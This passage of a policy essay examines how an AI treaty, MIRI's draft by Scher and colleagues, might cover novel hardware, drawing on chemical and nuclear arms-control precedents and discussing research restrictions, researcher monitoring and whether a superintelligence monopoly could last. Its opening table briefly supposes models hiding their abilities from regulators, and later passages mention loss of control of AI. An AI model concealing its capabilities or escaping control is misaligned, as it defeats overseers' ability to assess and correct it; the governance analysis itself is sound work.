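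| Optical machine, 64 Lightmatter processors | No, about 4 H100s | Only if it can run the task | No, 5 kW | Perhaps, through packaging | Only if the owner is large | Yes, if it runs a dangerous model |
| Neuron culture, 20 CL1s | No agreed conversion | No, it can't run the task | No, 0.5 kW | Perhaps, through electrode arrays | No | No, its abilities are trivial |
| Emulation, 1,250 H100s | Yes for the chips, perhaps not for training | Yes for the chips | No, 1.6 MW | Yes, through chips and microscopes | Yes, if it paid for the scan | Yes, unless it hides its abilities |
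| Small model, 16 H100s | No | No | No, 20 kW | No | Perhaps not | Yes, unless it hides its abilities |

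## Writing rules for hardware that has not been invented

A regulator can measure a new machine only after learning that it exists. A treaty meant to last for decades would also have to cover machines that do not yet exist. Its drafters could ban a purpose regardless of the technology, make the rules easy to amend, or restrict the research that leads to new hardware. Governments have tried each of these approaches with chemical or nuclear weapons.

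### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, it defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Under the convention's general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

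The convention also has three lists, called schedules, that guide inspectors. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states must describe the facilities that work with these chemicals, declare past and planned activities every year, report transfers and accept inspections. But using a toxic chemical as a weapon is illegal whether or not the chemical is listed.

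This mattered for the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed. Naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new kind of weapon. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in the English city of Salisbury. The chemical was not listed, but the convention already prohibited its use.

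Governments could face the same dilemma with AI hardware. An intelligence agency that discovered a cheap way to train models on modified flash memory might not want to reveal it by adding the hardware to a public list of banned machines. A ban defined by purpose would let governments act without describing the method.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added two broad families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) estimates that the family definitions cover about 300 billion different molecules, not counting some further variations. Yet in August 2020, a little over two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on the list. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

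The general-purpose criterion made that poisoning illegal too, but it did not provide evidence of who was responsible. Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with documents that did not answer them. Kelle also asks how an official is supposed to know what someone intends to do with a chemical.

Intentions are even harder to judge with computers, because the same rack of accelerators can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, whereas few people have an innocent reason to make a nerve agent. A test based on purpose would also miss some dangers, since a company might intend to build a helpful assistant and end up with a system it can't control.

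The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, tried to avoid the problem of intent in an earlier version of its treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but they would have to show that the project had exceeded a limit measured in operations. The treaty would need a different presumption for a machine with no meaningful count of operations.

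The convention's rule about types and quantities may be more useful. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls it the "Principle of Consistency". Applied to computing, it would require an organisation's equipment to fit its stated work. A drug company might need a few hundred neuron cultures, but probably not 100,000 of them linked together. A university that studies mouse brains has no use for 48,000 electron microscopes. The rule suits specialised equipment better than GPUs, because a cloud company could justify almost any number of them.

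### Amending the rules

The chemical lists changed slowly, even after the attack in Salisbury had shown that they were incomplete:

| Step | Date | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | 0 |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose an amendment | 16 October 2018 | 7 |
| The OPCW's executive council recommends it | 14 January 2019 | 10 |
| Russia objects | April 2019 | 13 |
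| Member states adopt it, with most of a rival Russian proposal | 27 November 2019 | 21 |
| New list takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 27 |

The proposal's date comes from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Much of the delay was political. Russia wanted to add a group of chemicals that did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and agreement came only after it dropped them. AI rules would have to be updated faster, because if the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall about twelvefold in 27 months.

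The nuclear rules leave more room for change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states aren't diverting it to weapons. Shea (1999), in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, gives the agency's definition of special fissionable material. The definition names plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and lets the agency's board add other materials.

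Two candidates were neptunium-237 and americium-241, which a country could in principle use in nuclear explosives. *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, reported a warning that a state could separate and stockpile both without breaking its agreements or facing any inspection. Adding them to the definition was likely to take time, but the IAEA planned to increase its monitoring of them anyway. A regulator could similarly start recording who makes and buys a new kind of computer, and decide later what counts as an operation.

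The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear supplier countries, also keeps a flexible list of equipment that needs export controls. Members have clarified the list since 1974, and each country applies it through its own export laws (United Nations, 2000). One category covers equipment for enriching uranium, whatever the type of machine. This let members add the parts of newer machines, such as gas centrifuges, as enrichment methods changed. An export list for AI could likewise have a heading for equipment that trains or runs neural networks, and officials could add details about spiking, analog and optical chips as these matured.

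Flexible systems like this bind only the countries that accept them. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more access to look for undeclared nuclear material. *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century* (Goldschmidt, 1999) reports that the agency had 223 safeguards agreements in force with 139 states. Each state had to agree to the new access separately.

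MIRI's clause letting the director of its technical body make urgent changes for thirty days would be much faster. The version in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies covers the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of an AI chip. If someone built a large computer from analog memory that fell outside that definition, lowering the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to one would not affect it, because the limit applies only to AI chips. The director could immediately restrict research on such machines but would need the executive council's approval to change the definition. Extending the clause to cover definitions would fix this.

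The council could also be an obstacle after the thirty days. In the earlier draft, it had 15 members and could decide by majority vote. MIRI's *Summary* of the later version says the council would start with only the United States and China and would act by consensus. If the new hardware came from one of those countries, its government could let the emergency rule expire. Majority voting would avoid this veto, but a superpower that lost an important vote could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice.

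### Restricting research

Emergency powers are useless against hardware that nobody has noticed, so MIRI's draft also tries to stop people from developing it. Article VIII, in the version by Scher and colleagues, would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds
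- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. The third category could cover analog memory cells and optical components as well as ordinary chips.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues say the agreement might later restrict connectomics and brain-inspired AI if either seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They also mention fast genetic algorithms, which improve programs through repeated mutation and selection, and older forms of AI based on hand-written rules. The earlier draft was stricter and immediately restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

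Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for including hardware. A data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide, and a new chipmaking method could create a supply chain that inspectors weren't watching. Their case for restricting algorithms is also relevant to hardware. People learn from far less data than current AI systems need, so much more efficient methods probably exist. If researchers found them, home computers might eventually be enough to build a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try. They argue that restricting relatively few researchers now would prevent a much more intrusive regime later.

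### Objections and replies

The boundaries of restricted research would be hard to draw. An engineer who improves flash memory for phones may also be improving analog memory for AI, and many discoveries in optical communication could help optical computing. Scher and colleagues propose that the international office answer questions about particular projects, as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. The comparison is limited because governments controlled most early nuclear weapons research, whereas private companies and universities already know a great deal about AI. Even the nuclear rules are legally uncertain when they apply to private individuals. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

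Restrictions could also deprive people of useful medicine and cheaper energy. Scher and colleagues expect the damage outside AI to be negligible, and their draft expressly permits research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. That would protect most medical research, but a discovery about how mouse brains learn could help both neurologists and AI developers. The loss of energy savings is harder to avoid, because the draft restricts chips for being efficient. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produces 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the generation before it, so a data centre that needed 10 megawatts can now do the same work with less than 2. A ban would prevent the next improvement of that kind. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has drawbacks, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them.

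Small laboratories are a more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to try developing a different kind of machine intelligence. They reply that most researchers want to stay within the law, and that governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. These two factors would probably slow secret work but might not stop all of it.

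Earlier treaties left out some activities that were hard to detect. For this reason, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts laboratories from declarations if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small experiments with optical or neuromorphic chips and start monitoring when a team tried to build thousands of chips. That seems reasonable for most hardware, because large-scale production takes years and is fairly easy to see. It would not work for a new algorithm that runs on computers people already own.

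A government that tracks AI researchers and decides what they may publish could use the same system against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. But two of them, Barnett and Scher, had earlier rated the risk of harmful lock-in as medium under both a global halt and light regulation, and as high under a US project to control AI. Their reply is therefore a stronger argument against a national monopoly than for choosing a halt over light regulation.

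### From chips to people

Any attempt to cover unknown hardware depends on information that a chip registry can't provide. Enforcing a ban on a purpose requires evidence of what people intend. Amending the rules in time requires knowing what laboratories are developing, and restricting research requires keeping track of researchers.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations, and monitor the employment of people who have worked in restricted fields. In the earlier draft, they also proposed monitoring these people's whereabouts. The table uses the later draft's estimates to show how many people a regime might want to watch, though the groups overlap.

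| Group | Approximate number | Why a regime might watch them |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | They could lead a secret project |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 | They know the best current methods |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | They could develop better methods |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | Some could help to make untracked chips |
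| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | They could use a method that needed little hardware |

Scher and colleagues do not propose monitoring all of these people. For hardware, they suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individual employees, because a small group would struggle to make its own chips. This argument is good while advanced chips depend on a few firms, but it becomes weaker if older factories can make useful AI hardware, and it hardly applies to neuron cultures or brain emulation. A regime meant to cover those would also have to monitor biologists, neuroscientists and microscope makers.

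The administrative work might be manageable. Interviewing each of the million hardware employees for an hour every year would take about 600 full-time interviewers, not counting preparation. It would be much harder to know whether people were telling the truth, and to persuade a free society to accept such interviews indefinitely.

A temporary halt would allow the monitoring to end eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent several years establishing a record of solving the problems that make advanced AI dangerous. They also want safeguards against misuse and concentrated power. A state that wanted a permanent monopoly would never stop monitoring, because it would treat any rival AI as a threat however safe the technology had become. It would also need to monitor more fields of research as they became relevant to AI.

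### Could a monopoly last?

There is a strong case that no state could keep this up forever. Cutting the annual risk of failure from 1%, as in the earlier example, to 0.1% would raise a regime's chance of lasting a century from 37% to 90%, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 37%. Any constant risk would eventually bring the regime down. The attempt could also become intolerable long before it failed, because the state would have to supervise science, manufacturing and a growing number of private lives.

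But the risk might not stay constant. If it started at 1% a year and halved every ten years, the regime would have about an 82% chance of never failing. These numbers are illustrative, but the disagreement is mainly about whether the dominant state would keep getting better at preventing escapes, and quickly enough, as people who think a monopoly could last have to believe.

Advanced AI is the best reason to think a state might succeed in policing research on new hardware. AI systems could read every patent application, purchase order and electricity bill, compare them with what each laboratory said it was doing, and conduct interviews. The state's opponents would have to design new hardware without equally good AI, and the state could require everyone to use research software that it monitored. Scher and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and warn of "permanent authoritarian lock-in"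 if a few people control superintelligence.

There are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. Components get cheaper, knowledge spreads, and officials may become careless after decades without an incident. People inside the regime could leak its technology or fight one another for control of it. A monopoly could therefore end without anyone inventing a new kind of computer.

Even if people found such a regime intolerable, they might be unable to end it. Past dictatorships have needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, far fewer people could refuse. The state would then depend on its AI systems to follow orders, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in a US project of this kind.
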